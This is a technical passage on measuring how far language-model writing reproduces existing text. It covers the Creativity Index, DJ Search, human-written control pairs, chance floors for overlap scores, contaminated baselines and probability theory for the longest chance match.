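Text from the largest model, Pythia-12B, was slightly more novel than human writing for runs of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. About 8% of the model's two-token runs were new, compared with 5% for people. The figures were 93% and 98% for ten-token runs, and 99% and 100% for hundred-token runs.

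This reverses RAVEN's result for both short and long n-grams. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and their training data may explain the difference. Within the Pythia family, the average longest match rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest model to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for human text. Liu, Min and colleagues also found slightly longer matches in text from larger models.

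The long matches are weak evidence about fiction, though. Many were software licences and standard program code, including a 64-token passage that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Because the models wrote without a prompt, they could produce code, while the human comparison texts were only Reddit posts and scientific papers, so some of the gap may come from the difference in genre.

The generation settings made a larger difference than whether Pythia or a person wrote the text. Only 71% of Pythia-12B's ten-token runs were new at a temperature of 0.5, and 69% at zero. Aerni and colleagues likewise found nearly the same overlap at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. Merrill and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable one overall. With eight candidates, the model produced one document with 408 consecutive tokens from the training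 data. Comparing two models therefore requires using the same settings for both.

### L-uniqueness and the Creativity Index

An n-novelty curve has a separate value for every length, and it counts runs, so one changed word affects many of them. Lu and colleagues, who took RedPajama as their reference corpus, count words instead. Their measure, *L-uniqueness*, is simply one minus coverage, with the whole corpus in place of a single source:

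uniq(x, L) = (words of x that lie in no run of L or more words that occurs in C) / (words in x)

Here x is the text and C is the reference corpus. The *Creativity Index* adds up the values for every minimum length from five to twelve:

CI(x) = uniq(x, 5) + uniq(x, 6) + … + uniq(x, 12)

Lu and colleagues chose this range because L-uniqueness was close to zero for most texts at five words or fewer and close to one at twelve or more. The highest possible index is 8. Some later studies divide the index by the number of lengths, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

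Take the 20-word sentence "At the end of the day the lighthouse keeper looked out of the window, counting nine green moons over Norway". Suppose the corpus contains "at the end of the day the" (seven words) and "looked out of the window" (five words) but no other run of five or more words from the sentence.

| Minimum length L | Words inside a match | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 8/20 (40%) |
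| 6 | 7 | 13/20 (65%) |
| 7 | 7 | 13/20 (65%) |
| 8 to 12 | 0 | 20/20 (100%) at each length |

The Creativity Index is 0.40 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 5 = 6.70, or 84% of the maximum. Most of that comes from the last five lengths, at which nothing in the sentence matches. Any novelist might use the phrases that do match, so the score measures how common the wording is and isn't by itself evidence of a source.

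Checking every run of five or more words in a 20-word sentence would take 136 searches. Lu and colleagues avoid most of them with an algorithm called DJ Search. When a phrase occurs in the corpus, the algorithm doesn't need to search for its parts, and when a phrase doesn't occur, it doesn't need to search for longer phrases that contain it.

The algorithm keeps track of the first and last words of the phrase it is checking, and works as follows:

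1. It starts with the first five words, "at the end of the", and finds them in the corpus.
2. It adds one word at a time until the search fails, which happens at "at the end of the day the lighthouse".
3. It drops the first word and searches for "the end of the day the lighthouse". After each failure it drops another word from the front, and it adds one at the end whenever fewer than five would remain.
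4. When it reaches "looked out of the window", the search succeeds and it begins adding words again.

The example takes 20 searches. Each search moves the start or the end of the phrase forward, never back, so the total can't exceed twice the number of words in the text. A 300-word story needs at most 600 searches, or about 12 seconds at infini-gram's speed. Checking every run would take nearly 44,000 searches and about 15 minutes. One pass works for any minimum length, because it finds the longest matches and the program can ignore those that are too short.

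DJ Search can also look for near-verbatim matches, such as "the old man fished alone" and "the elderly man fished by himself". It uses Word Mover's Distance, which represents the meaning of each word as a list of numbers. For each important word in one phrase, the program finds the closest word in the other, then averages these distances. It does this in both directions and keeps the larger average, so the phrases have to resemble each other throughout.

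This comparison is slow, so the program runs it only when there is no exact match, and only on the documents that a keyword search ranks as most similar to the text. The program can therefore miss a paraphrase in a document that otherwise has little in common with the text.

### What Lu and colleagues found

Lu and colleagues compared human writing with text from five models, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. The human texts were 100 extracts from novels, 100 popular modern poems and 100 famous speeches. The models received an opening sentence or line from human writing of the same kind and wrote up to 288 tokens. The novels were newer than RedPajama, but the poems and speeches were already online, so the researchers first removed documents that copied, quoted or cited them.

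With exact matches only, the average human index was 52.2% higher than the models' in novels, 31.1% higher in poems and 115.3% higher in speeches. Differences between the models were small and not statistically significant. Asking ChatGPT to be bold or original made no significant difference, so a dull prompt doesn't seem to explain the gap.

When near-verbatim matches also counted, the gap for novels rose from 52.2% to 102.5%. The effect was clearest for long matches. When matches had to be at least eleven words long, the gap in L-uniqueness between people and Ai2's OLMo model was 3.7% for exact matches and 16.3% with paraphrases included. Some of the models' longer passages therefore had new wording but were close to existing text in meaning.

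Part of the effect seems to come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to further train a model that has already learned to predict text. Lu and colleagues compared models before and after this stage and found that it lowered the index by an average of 30.1% for exact matches, but only 8.9% when paraphrases counted too. They suspect that the models had settled on phrasing that people like. Ai2 observed that later training largely stops long copying. The two findings are compatible because the index also counts five-word phrases, and a model can use more of those while reproducing fewer whole passages.

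Lu and colleagues also measured each text's L-uniqueness against only the 50 documents that together covered most of it, counting matches of at least five words, including paraphrases. The average was 32.8% for the models and 56.6% for people, so the models' matches were concentrated in fewer documents. Fifty documents are still far too many to identify a source, and they warn that a match may not show that a model memorized a specific document, because the same fragment can appear in many.

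Human scores varied widely too. The index of *The Hunger Games* was 35.4% higher than that of *Twilight*, a bigger difference than the gap between people and models in poetry. An investigator therefore can't infer much about one story from the average gap between people and models. The human sample was also mostly published or famous writing, and an ordinary writer's score might be closer to the models'.

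GPT-4 needed a different corpus because its training data extended about two years beyond RedPajama's, so phrases from newer text would have looked original. Lu and colleagues had three smaller models of a similar age continue 150,000 sentences from RedPajama and used the continuations as the corpus. Against that corpus, the human index for novels was 30.3% higher than GPT-4's. This mainly shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' writing more than human writing does, which could come from shared training data or similar phrasing habits. The index doesn't measure overlap with human writing here.

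### How much the range of lengths matters

A different group, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), showed in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* that the index depends heavily on which phrase lengths it includes. They compared 150 plots by people with 150 by language models, averaging L-uniqueness over four ranges of minimum length. They used two reference corpora, the Pile's validation set and a larger sample of Dolma.

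| Lengths included | People (Pile) | Models (Pile) | People (Dolma) | Models (Dolma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 to 11 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

With the Dolma sample, the human score is 85% higher than the models' if only five-word matches count, but 12% higher if matches of five to eleven words count. The gap shrinks because few texts have matches of nine or more words, so each extra length adds a value close to one to both scores and brings them closer together. For the lighthouse sentence, the average is 57% over lengths of five to seven words and 84% over five to twelve.

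People score higher in every row and with both corpora, so the criticism casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on its direction. A figure such as 52.2% means little without the range of phrase lengths used to calculate it. Lu and colleagues' results aren't all comparable with each other, because their GPT-4 experiment stopped at seven words while the others went up to twelve.

The choice of corpus also changes the scores. When only five-word matches count, the same human plots score 0.65 with the Pile's validation set and 0.48 with the Dolma sample. Both corpora are far smaller than RedPajama, which would probably give even lower scores. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same corpus and the same match lengths.

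Lu, Liu and colleagues left well-known films out of the human plots to avoid matches with existing summaries, which probably raised the human scores. They also found that near-verbatim matching gave about the same results as exact matching, whereas in the earlier study it nearly doubled the gap for novels. The two studies used different texts and corpora, so it isn't clear whether near-verbatim matching generally makes a difference.

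The index also measures wording, not ideas. Lu, Liu and colleagues found nearly the same average score for unusual solutions to practical problems (0.76) as for conventional ones (0.75). Depending on its wording, a story could score low despite a strange premise or high despite a familiar plot.

### Newer models

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) applied the index to more recent models in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They collected 100 human stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. They computed the index with RedPajama and lengths from five to twelve, then compared it with ratings by 115 readers who didn't know which stories were machine-written.

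The index had almost no relation to the readers' judgments. Its rank correlation was 0.07 with rated creativity and at most 0.11 with any other quality, including originality and surprise. Each story had only about two ratings, and most of the readers were native Italian speakers who could choose a translated version, so noise in the ratings probably hid some of any real relationship. Even so, the result doesn't support treating the index as a measure of how creative a story seems. It doesn't affect the index's use as a measure of how much of a text's wording already exists.

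The age of the corpus is a more serious problem for that use. RedPajama dates from 2023, so a phrase that one of these five models learned from a later page would count as new. The human stories come from forum posts that were online before 2023, so a story can match itself unless someone removes the copies first.

*CreativityPrism* ran the index on 17 models released between December 2023 and April 2025. Overall creativity scores rose with release date, but the paper similarly warns that newer models have an advantage on measures that reward text unlike existing writing. If training data grows while the search corpus stays the same, a rising index could mean that models are becoming more original or only that more of their sources are missing from the corpus. Searching a newer corpus would help to separate the two explanations, but an investigator would also have to recompute the older models'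 scores.

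## Human-written control pairs and what they show

The same overlap score can look suspicious or ordinary depending on how an investigator builds the control pairs. The score that the control pairs reach is the *chance floor*.

### What each kind of control rules out

Suppose a model's 1,000-word story about a lighthouse keeper shares seven consecutive words, "up the stairs to the lamp room", with a story that a person published in 1998. The simplest controls are pairs of unrelated stories written by different people. If, across several hundred pairs, the longest passage shared by the two stories in a pair is rarely more than four words, common phrases probably don't explain a match of seven. But most of these pairs would combine stories on different subjects, such as a war story and a romance, and two lighthouse stories are more likely to use the same words.

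Matched human pairs deal with this problem. The investigator picks human-written stories that resemble the disputed ones in genre, period and length, such as other sea stories from the 1990s. If the model wrote from a prompt, good controls are stories that different people wrote from a single prompt, because a shared prompt pushes writers towards the same names and objects. The Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts is a convenient source. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) takes its human stories from a collection of 303,358 prompt-and-story pairs from the forum, in which one prompt can have several stories. A prompt with ten stories provides 45 control pairs.

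Some of this material is unsuitable for control pairs. One prompt limits the story of 100 years of a character's life to ten words, which leaves no room for a long match. The study also keeps duplicate stories because it measures how often people produce the same thing. Anyone building control pairs has to remove these duplicates, since one writer may have copied the other.

Two texts by the same author are a useful control when someone complains that a model writes like a particular novelist. Writers repeat themselves, some far more than others. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) counted the 7-grams that pairs of scientific articles had in common. To pick out the more significant cases, it required at least 100 shared 7-grams for articles with a common author, but only 20 for other pairs. Only six of one author's 217 articles contained previously published text, while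 another author's articles overlapped densely. Roughly a thousand authors reused a significant amount of their own text in at least 60% of their articles.

The 100 product reviewers whom Gupta and Ishihara studied also repeated themselves, even though none of them had reviewed two products of the same category. Their repeated phrases therefore came mostly from habit and not from a shared subject. In the earlier count of exact sentence matches, every model except Gemini 3 Pro was below this human baseline. Looser matching changes this result slightly. Between the reviewers' own texts, 115 sentences had a trigram Jaccard similarity above 0.3, compared with 171 for DeepSeek 3.2 with the detailed prompt.

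A model that scores below the same-author floor may still have copied, because a sentence that a novelist reuses out of habit could be copied when it appears in someone else's work. This control is best for ruling out imitation of style as an explanation for a very high score, such as Gemini's.

Another option is to compare the same story with other sources. If the lighthouse story also shares seven-word passages with many other sea stories, the model probably just uses common phrases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this control with research papers. It gave models, including GPT-6-sol, the title and abstract of a published paper and had them write their own. It then compared each result with its source, excluding the abstract, and with an unrelated paper. The GPT papers shared almost no 13-grams with their sources and none with the unrelated papers.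 The few matches included a bibliographic reference, the titles that the models had been given and a table of statistics that many papers print. The result was much the same for sources from a 2019 conference, which were probably in the models' training data.

These controls all guard against false alarms, while positive controls guard against missed matches. *More of the same?* (2026), a study of whether scientific papers are losing originality, used both types to check its detector. It made 2,000 positive pairs by rearranging blocks of words within passages. Its 4,000 negative pairs comprised 700 from the same paper, 1,300 on the same topic and 2,000 with no connection. Grouping the negatives this way shows whether false alarms come from a shared subject or occur in all three groups. But a rearranged passage still contains its original phrases, so a detector that finds it might miss a paraphrase.

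Positive controls for fiction should therefore resemble the suspected kind of borrowing. Proven plagiarism suits a test for copied sentences, while retellings suit a test for looser borrowing. Charles and Mary Lamb's *Tales from Shakespeare*, for example, retells the plays in prose and keeps some of the original wording. An investigator can also make positive controls by giving a model the 1998 story and asking it to retell it with different names. If these retellings score no higher than unrelated pairs, a low score for the disputed story is no evidence that it is original.

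| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated human texts | Idiom and coincidence |
| Human texts matched for genre, period, length and prompt | Shared conventions, subject and starting point |
| Two texts by one author | A writer's habits of phrasing |
| The model's text and unrelated sources | The model's general liking for common phrases |
| A pair with certain borrowing | A test too weak to find borrowing |

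### Why length and genre have to match

Longer texts tend to share longer passages by chance, because there are more places where a match could begin. Two 1,000-word stories have about a million pairs of starting positions, while a 1,000-word story and a 100,000-word novel have about 100 million. If, for illustration, each extra word made a chance match ten times rarer, this hundredfold increase would add about two words to the longest chance match. Anyone who tests a story against a novel but uses pairs of short stories as controls will therefore underestimate how long a chance match can be.

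The usual remedy is to cut texts to the same length. Merrill and colleagues compared 1,000-token model-written documents with the first 1,000 tokens of human-written ones. This works well for searching a large corpus. But in a dispute about one source, cutting the source might remove the borrowed passage, so it is safer to keep the source whole and find control novels of about the same length.

Genre can matter even more. In Aerni and colleagues' study, explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did, depending on the model, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Within creative writing, half of the models' fictional travel blog posts had more than 5% of their text in matches of at least fifty characters, while half of their r/WritingPrompts stories had none. Almost any short story would therefore look original if travel blogs were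 the controls. The choice of controls also affected the results for the AI bestsellers described earlier, whose excess of stock phrases was much larger compared with prize-winning fiction than with other bestsellers.

Some differences in genre do not matter. Merrill and colleagues found similar novelty curves for Reddit posts and scientific papers, although the two read very differently. Because it is hard to guess in advance which differences matter, it is safer to match genre anyway or to check several genres separately.

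The period of the controls matters because vocabulary and stock phrases change over time. Two Victorian ghost stories share phrases that a modern one lacks, so a pastiche of Victorian fiction needs Victorian controls.

In the most closely matched control pairs, the model and the human write about the same content. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker* and checked that none were in the training data of the two Ai2 models they studied. Each model received summaries of 25 passages and wrote new passages of similar length. Twenty-six professional writers then rated individual phrases from the human and model passages. The analysis adjusted for some subjects inviting more unusual phrasing than others. The odds that a rater judged a phrase creative were about half as high for the older Ai2 model as for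 the human authors.

A summary used as a prompt can carry over wording from the original, as Liu and colleagues found with plot summaries of novels. Anyone who compares the model's passage with the original has to exclude the summary's wording, as with any other prompt.

### The two chance floors for bmc@5

The choice of control makes a large difference to bmc@5, the pooled measure of how much of a book models reproduce. To find out what the score would be without any copying, Liu and colleagues paired each of 30 books with three unrelated books chosen at random. They scored every pair twice, once by comparing the two books directly and once by comparing the first book with what models had written from plot summaries of the unrelated book.

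| The 30 books compared with | Pairs | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of an unrelated book | 90 | 0.90% | 0.69% | 0.56 |
| Model generations for an unrelated book | 270 | 11.10% | 10.21% | 4.41 |

The comparison with generations has three times as many pairs because it uses three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned all three, that is, trained them further, to expand plot summaries into full prose.

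The text should not derive from the test book in either comparison, yet the average is twelve times higher with generations. The most likely reason is pooling. Liu and colleagues divide each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and the model writes 100 versions of each. A 90,000-word book yields about 225 excerpts and 22,500 generations, or roughly nine million words. The direct comparison uses only the 90,000 words of the other book. With generations, the program marks a phrase in the test book, such as "at the end of the", as reproduced if it appears even once in the nine million words.

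If one unrelated book covers 0.9% of another by chance, 100 independent books would together cover roughly 1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰⁰, or 60%. The measured figure is 11%, which about 13 independent books would produce. It is lower partly because 100 versions of one scene repeat much of the same wording. Common phrases also match repeatedly, while many of a novel's sentences are too distinctive to match anything.

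Pooling may be only part of the explanation, because models might also use more stock phrases than novelists do. To separate the two causes, someone would have to pool nine million words of human fiction and score them against the same 30 books.

These floors matter most for the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and Liu and colleagues had not fine-tuned. Its average bmc@5 over 81 books was 7.36%. This is only two-thirds of the floor for generations, which suggests no copying at all. It is also eight times the floor for unrelated books, so someone using only that floor could conclude that GPT-4o reproduces far more of these novels than chance would explain.

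The floor for generations is the fairer comparison, because GPT-4o's score also pools 100 attempts at each excerpt. The match lengths support the same conclusion, since none of GPT-4o's matches was longer than 26 words, even counting any wording it took from the plot summaries. The comparison still isn't exact, because fine-tuned models wrote the control text, and their prose may resemble published novels more than GPT-4o's normally does. The floor also covers only 30 of the 81 books. A better control would score each book against the ordinary GPT-4o's generations for other books.

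The choice of floor matters much less for the fine-tuned models, because their averages are far above either floor. They averaged 35.24% on new books by the author whose work they had trained on, and models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels averaged 48.54% on books by other authors. Most of the covered words are still in short matches. In the tests on other authors, 76.6% were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% in matches of fifty or more. Some of the short matches are probably coincidences, but the long ones can't be.

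Results for the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were mixed. It scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, so its lowest score is no higher than the floor for generations. Scores of individual pairs vary around that floor with a standard deviation of 4.41, so a pair with no borrowing could easily reach 15%, and one book at that level would be weak evidence. Judging such cases requires the whole distribution of control scores, from which a p-value can be calculated.

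### People and models on the same writing tasks

Aerni and colleagues searched the web for matches to both human and generated writing on the same tasks, rather than comparing pairs of texts. The human score serves as a control because it measures how much existing text a person reproduces in an ordinary story, without anyone having to name a source.

The researchers used 3,696 prompts covering 15 tasks, which they grouped into creative, explanatory and argumentative writing. The creative prompts included 1,000 from r/WritingPrompts, and 20 each for satire, fictional letters, travel blogs and personal blogs. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google answered the prompts. Because the researchers had written many of the prompts themselves, they also checked about 73,000 real conversations between people and older chatbots. They found similar overlap there, so it is unlikely that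 unusual prompts caused it.

Human texts were available for three of the tasks. They were the 1,000 r/WritingPrompts stories, 1,000 answers from r/explainlikeimfive (a forum where people ask for simple explanations) and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. The researchers compared the IMDb reviews with three generated reviews for each film.

They chose the stories with some care:

1. They downloaded the posts that appeared on r/WritingPrompts between May and July 2024, after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have learned from them.
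2. They left out poems and took one story for each prompt, the one whose length was closest to 500 words.
3. They kept the 1,000 prompts whose stories were closest to that length.
4. They gave each prompt's title to the models.

If a human story were in a model's training data, the model might reproduce it, and the comparison would be between a story and its own copy. The dates guard against this, though less so for Google's two Gemini 1.5 models, because their cutoff date is unknown. The web collection that the researchers searched ended in March 2022, so the stories couldn't match themselves there either.

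Their score, the *overlap rate*, measures coverage in characters instead of words and counts only matches of at least 50 characters. A 2,500-character story with one 75-character match has an overlap rate of 3%.

The Gemini models were lowest in the 7% to 15% range mentioned earlier, and Claude 3 Opus was highest. These averages weight each type of writing equally, so they are much higher than the rates for stories.

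People's median overlap rate was zero for stories, explanations and reviews. The models' medians went as high as 7.5%, and only OpenAI's GPT models had a median of zero, for stories alone. The models' average rates were also higher than people's for stories and explanations. Almost every text by a person or a model contained a match of 30 characters, so the models differed from people in producing longer matches more often.

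These results are better evidence about how models write in general than about who wrote a particular story. The typical human story and the typical GPT story both score zero, so a zero doesn't show who wrote a story. Positive scores are more common among models' stories, but many human stories also contain a fifty-character match. The models' overlap was nearly twice as high for news events from before their training cutoff as for later ones, which is also evidence about models in general.

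The gap also depends on the model's instructions. On tasks other than the book reviews and the three with human texts, the researchers added an instruction to write something that no one could find online. The average fell from about 16% to 6% for the Llama 3.1 models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Some outputs still contained copied passages of 600 to 700 characters. A human baseline is therefore a fair comparison only for a model given its users' normal instructions.

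### Results for newer models

The newest models in Aerni and colleagues' main comparison date from 2024. Later studies have reused parts of the design, though with different tasks or measures.

*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026), a study of models that imitate individual authors, uses the same overlap rate but counts matches of 25 characters or more. That is only four or five words, so chance matches will be far more common. The study calculates the rate against the imitated author's texts and again against the whole training collection. Both figures help because a phrase that many authors use is weaker evidence of copying than one found only in the imitated author's work.

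Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared open models with reference texts on several tasks, including finishing a story and writing a line of poetry. They measured the share of n-grams in each text that were missing from the model's training data. For story endings, about 77% of the 6-grams from Pythia-12B were new, compared with 78% in the reference stories. For poetry, 71% of the 5-grams from the instruction-tuned version of Ai2's OLMo-7B were new, compared with 36% in the reference lines.

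The OLMo result also differs from Lu and colleagues' finding that further training after the next-word stage makes a model's wording less original. In poetry by the version of OLMo without that training, only 41% of the 5-grams were new. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree because they searched different corpora. Padmakumar and colleagues searched the models' training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of web text. Padmakumar and colleagues also had only one pair of models to compare.

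The models from 2025 and 2026 are harder to test in this way because their training data is private. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 write five passages each and collected ratings of those too. The odds that writers would judge a phrase creative were again about half as high in these passages as in those by the *New Yorker* authors. But they used the open Ai2 models for their main analysis of n-gram novelty, because it can be measured accurately only when the training corpus is known.

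The evidence on the newest models therefore comes mainly from comparisons with named sources, such as the product reviews and research papers above. The results may not hold for fiction from the same models.

### When the human baseline is contaminated

Human writing is a good control only if the writers didn't copy. In Aerni and colleagues' study, the human film reviews had an average overlap rate above 7%, although their median was zero. The researchers looked up the longest match in each of the 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 were copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 came from other websites. The longest copied passages were in the human reviews, so comparing the worst cases would have made the models look more original than the reviewers.

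Plagiarism probably doesn't explain the whole average. The 135 reviews are 3.1% of the 4,388, so if every review counts equally, they added at most 3.1 percentage points to the average. The rest must come from reviews with smaller overlaps. Some of those may be partial copies, but others could contain cast lists, famous quotations or stock phrases.

Deleting every human text with a high score would be circular, because the control would then look original by construction. Thirteen of the 135 reviews had high scores but weren't among the copies that the researchers identified. A fair baseline should include texts like these unless there is evidence of copying besides the score, such as an older review with the same wording. It is also better to report the results with and without any removed texts. The median is useful because a few plagiarists hardly affect it.

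The Pile's validation documents have a different kind of contamination. Researchers often hold out such documents from a collection as a sample of new human writing, but web collections contain many copies of the same pages, so some held-out text also appears in the training data. A quarter of the Pile's validation documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with its training data. Of the 500 that Merrill and colleagues checked, 13.6% shared a run of 100 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% appeared there in full.

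They checked this against an estimate of how long a chance match could plausibly be. They assumed that at least 90% of the tokens in a passage are hard enough to predict that each makes a chance match about 3.5 times less likely. Over 23 tokens, the probability falls by a factor of about 160 billion, which is close to the size of the Pile (334 billion tokens), so almost every run of 23 or more tokens should be new. The validation documents contained far more runs already in the Pile than this estimate predicts, while Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's collection date did not. The strong assumption about predictability fails for quotations and legal boilerplate, but the excess in the validation documents was too large for this to matter much.

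Using the contaminated validation documents as the human baseline would have reversed the study's conclusion. The longest match averaged 29.9 tokens in those documents, 4.7 in the newer human texts and 6.2 in the output of Pythia-12B. The model's matches were about 30% longer than those in the newer human texts, but only about a fifth as long as those in the validation documents, which would have made the model look more original than people.

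A baseline can also fail because people didn't write it. The reference stories in Padmakumar and colleagues' study come from TinyStories, which researchers generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The small gap in story endings therefore compares one group of language models with another and is weak evidence about human writers. Some of the poetry lines may have been online when the training data was collected. Those lines would match their own copies in that data and look unoriginal, which could explain part of OLMo's large lead.

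Choosing human texts by date can't solve all of these problems. Older texts are likely to be in a model's training data or in the corpus used for the search. Newer ones avoid that, but their writers may have used a chatbot. Even the Reddit stories from 2024 could include some machine-written ones, and the risk is greater for the 2026 posts that a test of the latest models would need. Stories from undigitised magazines would avoid both problems, but finding enough of the right length and genre would take far longer than downloading a forum.

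## Deciding whether an overlap is larger than chance

Control pairs show how much overlap arises without copying, but an investigator still has to decide whether a particular score is too high to be a coincidence. Probability theory gives a rough answer for the longest shared passage. Ranking the suspected pair among control pairs gives a better answer, provided the investigator also accounts for how the suspected source was found.

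### How long a match chance produces

The theory began with the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, who worked out how long the longest run of heads in n coin tosses is likely to be. If the coin lands heads with probability p, a run of k heads starts at any given toss with probability pᵏ. The run could start at about n places, so the longest run should have the length k that makes n × pᵏ about 1. That length is ln(n) / ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times should give a longest run of about ten heads.

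Two texts can be compared in the same way, with "the two words are the same" in place of "heads". Arratia and Waterman (1985), in *An Erdős-Rényi Law with Shifts*, extended the result to sequences that can slide past each other. A shared passage can start at any of the m words of one text and any of the n words of the other, so there are m × n possible starting points:

longest match ≈ ln(mn) / ln(1/p)

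Letting one of two equal-length sequences slide along the other doubles the expected length of their longest match. In Arratia and Waterman's DNA example, two 18-letter stretches have at most three matching letters in a row when lined up from the start, but six when one can slide.

p is the chance that two words, one drawn at random from each text, are the same. If each word makes up the same share of both texts, p is the sum of the squares of those shares. A word that makes up 6% of the text, as "the" might, adds 0.06², or 0.0036. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara (2015), in *Computational Constancy Measures of Texts*, showed that Yule's K, an old measure of vocabulary richness, is essentially this sum multiplied by 10,000. In books by a single author, K was almost stable after 10,000 words, so an investigator can estimate p from part of a novel.

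Suppose that p is 0.01. A 3,000-word story and an 80,000-word novel have 240 million starting points, and ln(240,000,000) / ln(100) = 19.3 / 4.6, or about four words. The result depends heavily on p:

| Texts compared | Longest match if p = 0.01 | Longest match if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two 1,000-word stories | 3.0 words | 6.0 words |
| 3,000-word story and 80,000-word novel | 4.2 words | 8.4 words |
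| 3,000-word story and 4.7 trillion tokens | 8.1 words | 16.1 words |

In *An Extreme Value Theory for Sequence Matching* (1986), Arratia, Gordon and Waterman calculated how far the longest match is likely to stray from this length. With p = 0.01, the standard deviation is only about 0.4 words, however long the texts are. The chance of a match of at least u words is at most about mn × pᵘ. For the story and the novel, this bound is 2.4% for five words and about two in a million for seven.

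The eight-word figure for the huge corpus is an upper estimate. In *Critical Phenomena in Sequence Matching* (1985), Arratia and Waterman showed that the true length can fall below the formula's value when one sequence is far longer than the other. The formula relies on the average number of matches, which a few unusual stories inflate. A story that contains a very common phrase may match a huge corpus thousands of times, but most stories don't contain that phrase, so their longest match is shorter.

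### Why real writing gives longer matches

The formula treats each word as an independent draw. Arratia, Gordon and Waterman report that unrelated DNA sequences behave much like this, but in writing each word depends on the words before it. If two stories both contain "at the end of", the next word is likely to be "the" in both, so the chance of another match is far higher than 1%. The last column of the table shows what happens if each extra word makes a match only ten times rarer, as in the previous section's illustration.

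The longest match also grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length for some sequences in which symbols depend on earlier ones, but with a different constant in place of ln(1/p). Arratia and Waterman covered sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and *On the shortest distance between orbits and the longest common substring* (Barros, Liao and Rousseau, 2018) covers a wider class in which the influence of earlier symbols fades quickly.

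Language seems to depart even from these versions. Dębowski (2016), in *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate*, reports the longest string of characters that occurs twice in each of 35 texts in English, French and German. Its length grew roughly as the cube of the logarithm of the text's length. When he shuffled the characters, it grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm. His fitted curves for Shakespeare's plays put the longest repeat in a million characters at about 94 characters for the real text and ten for the shuffled text.

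Dębowski proves that typical models with limited memory can't produce such growth, because they always leave some minimum doubt about the next symbol. In real writing, someone who recognises a refrain or a quotation can be almost certain of what comes next. His figures describe repetition within a text or one playwright's work, and two different authors presumably repeat each other much less. The figures show that the simple formula's estimate is too low for real writing, but not by how much for a particular pair of stories.

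A better estimate of p doesn't solve the problem, because a shared passage depends on the order of the words as well as how often each one occurs. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara found that Yule's K settles at the same value after they shuffle the words of a text, because K depends only on word frequencies.

The formula is still a useful first check, because a match no longer than the length it gives needs no special explanation. To decide about a real story, though, the investigator needs scores from human writing.

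### Ranking the suspected pair among the controls

In the lighthouse example from the previous section, a generated story and a story from 1998 share seven consecutive words. Suppose an investigator collects 20 human-written sea stories of similar length and period, none of which borrows from another. Pairing each story with every other gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 control pairs. Nine of these pairs share a passage of at least seven words.

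The share of pairs expected to score this high without any copying is the *p-value* (unrelated to the p in the formula above). With N control pairs, r of which match or exceed the suspected pair's score, it is:

(r + 1) / (N + 1) = (9 + 1) / (190 + 1) = 10/191, or about 0.05

Unrelated sea stories therefore share a passage at least this long about one time in twenty, so the p-value is 0.05. For two 1,000-word stories, the formula with p = 0.01 gives a chance of one in 100 million. The p-value is only the chance of such a match between stories written without copying, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the model copied.

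The added ones count the suspected pair itself. If nothing sets that pair apart from the controls, it is equally likely to land in any of the 191 places in the ranking, so it finishes in the top ten with probability 10/191. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that the simpler ratio r/N produces too many false alarms. With 20 controls, a cutoff of r/N ≤ 0.05 flags any pair that ranks first or second out of 21, which happens 9.5% of the time by chance. The simpler ratio can even be zero, although a pair no different from the controls will rank above all 20 of them by chance once in 21 tries. Matches are measured in whole words, so ties are common, and a control that ties with the suspected pair should count towards r.

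With N control pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so 190 pairs can't show that a match is a one-in-a-thousand event. *permApprox* (2026) describes a way to estimate smaller p-values by fitting a smooth curve to the highest control scores and extending it. That would be risky for shared passages, because a quotation that two writers both know can produce a match far longer than any in a small set of controls, and the fitted curve wouldn't account for that.

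#### Pairs that share a story

The 190 pairs come from only 20 stories, so each story appears in 19 of them. If one author uses many stock phrases about the sea, that author's story may produce most of the long matches. This doesn't bias the p-value on average, but it makes the p-value much less certain than one from 190 independent pairs.

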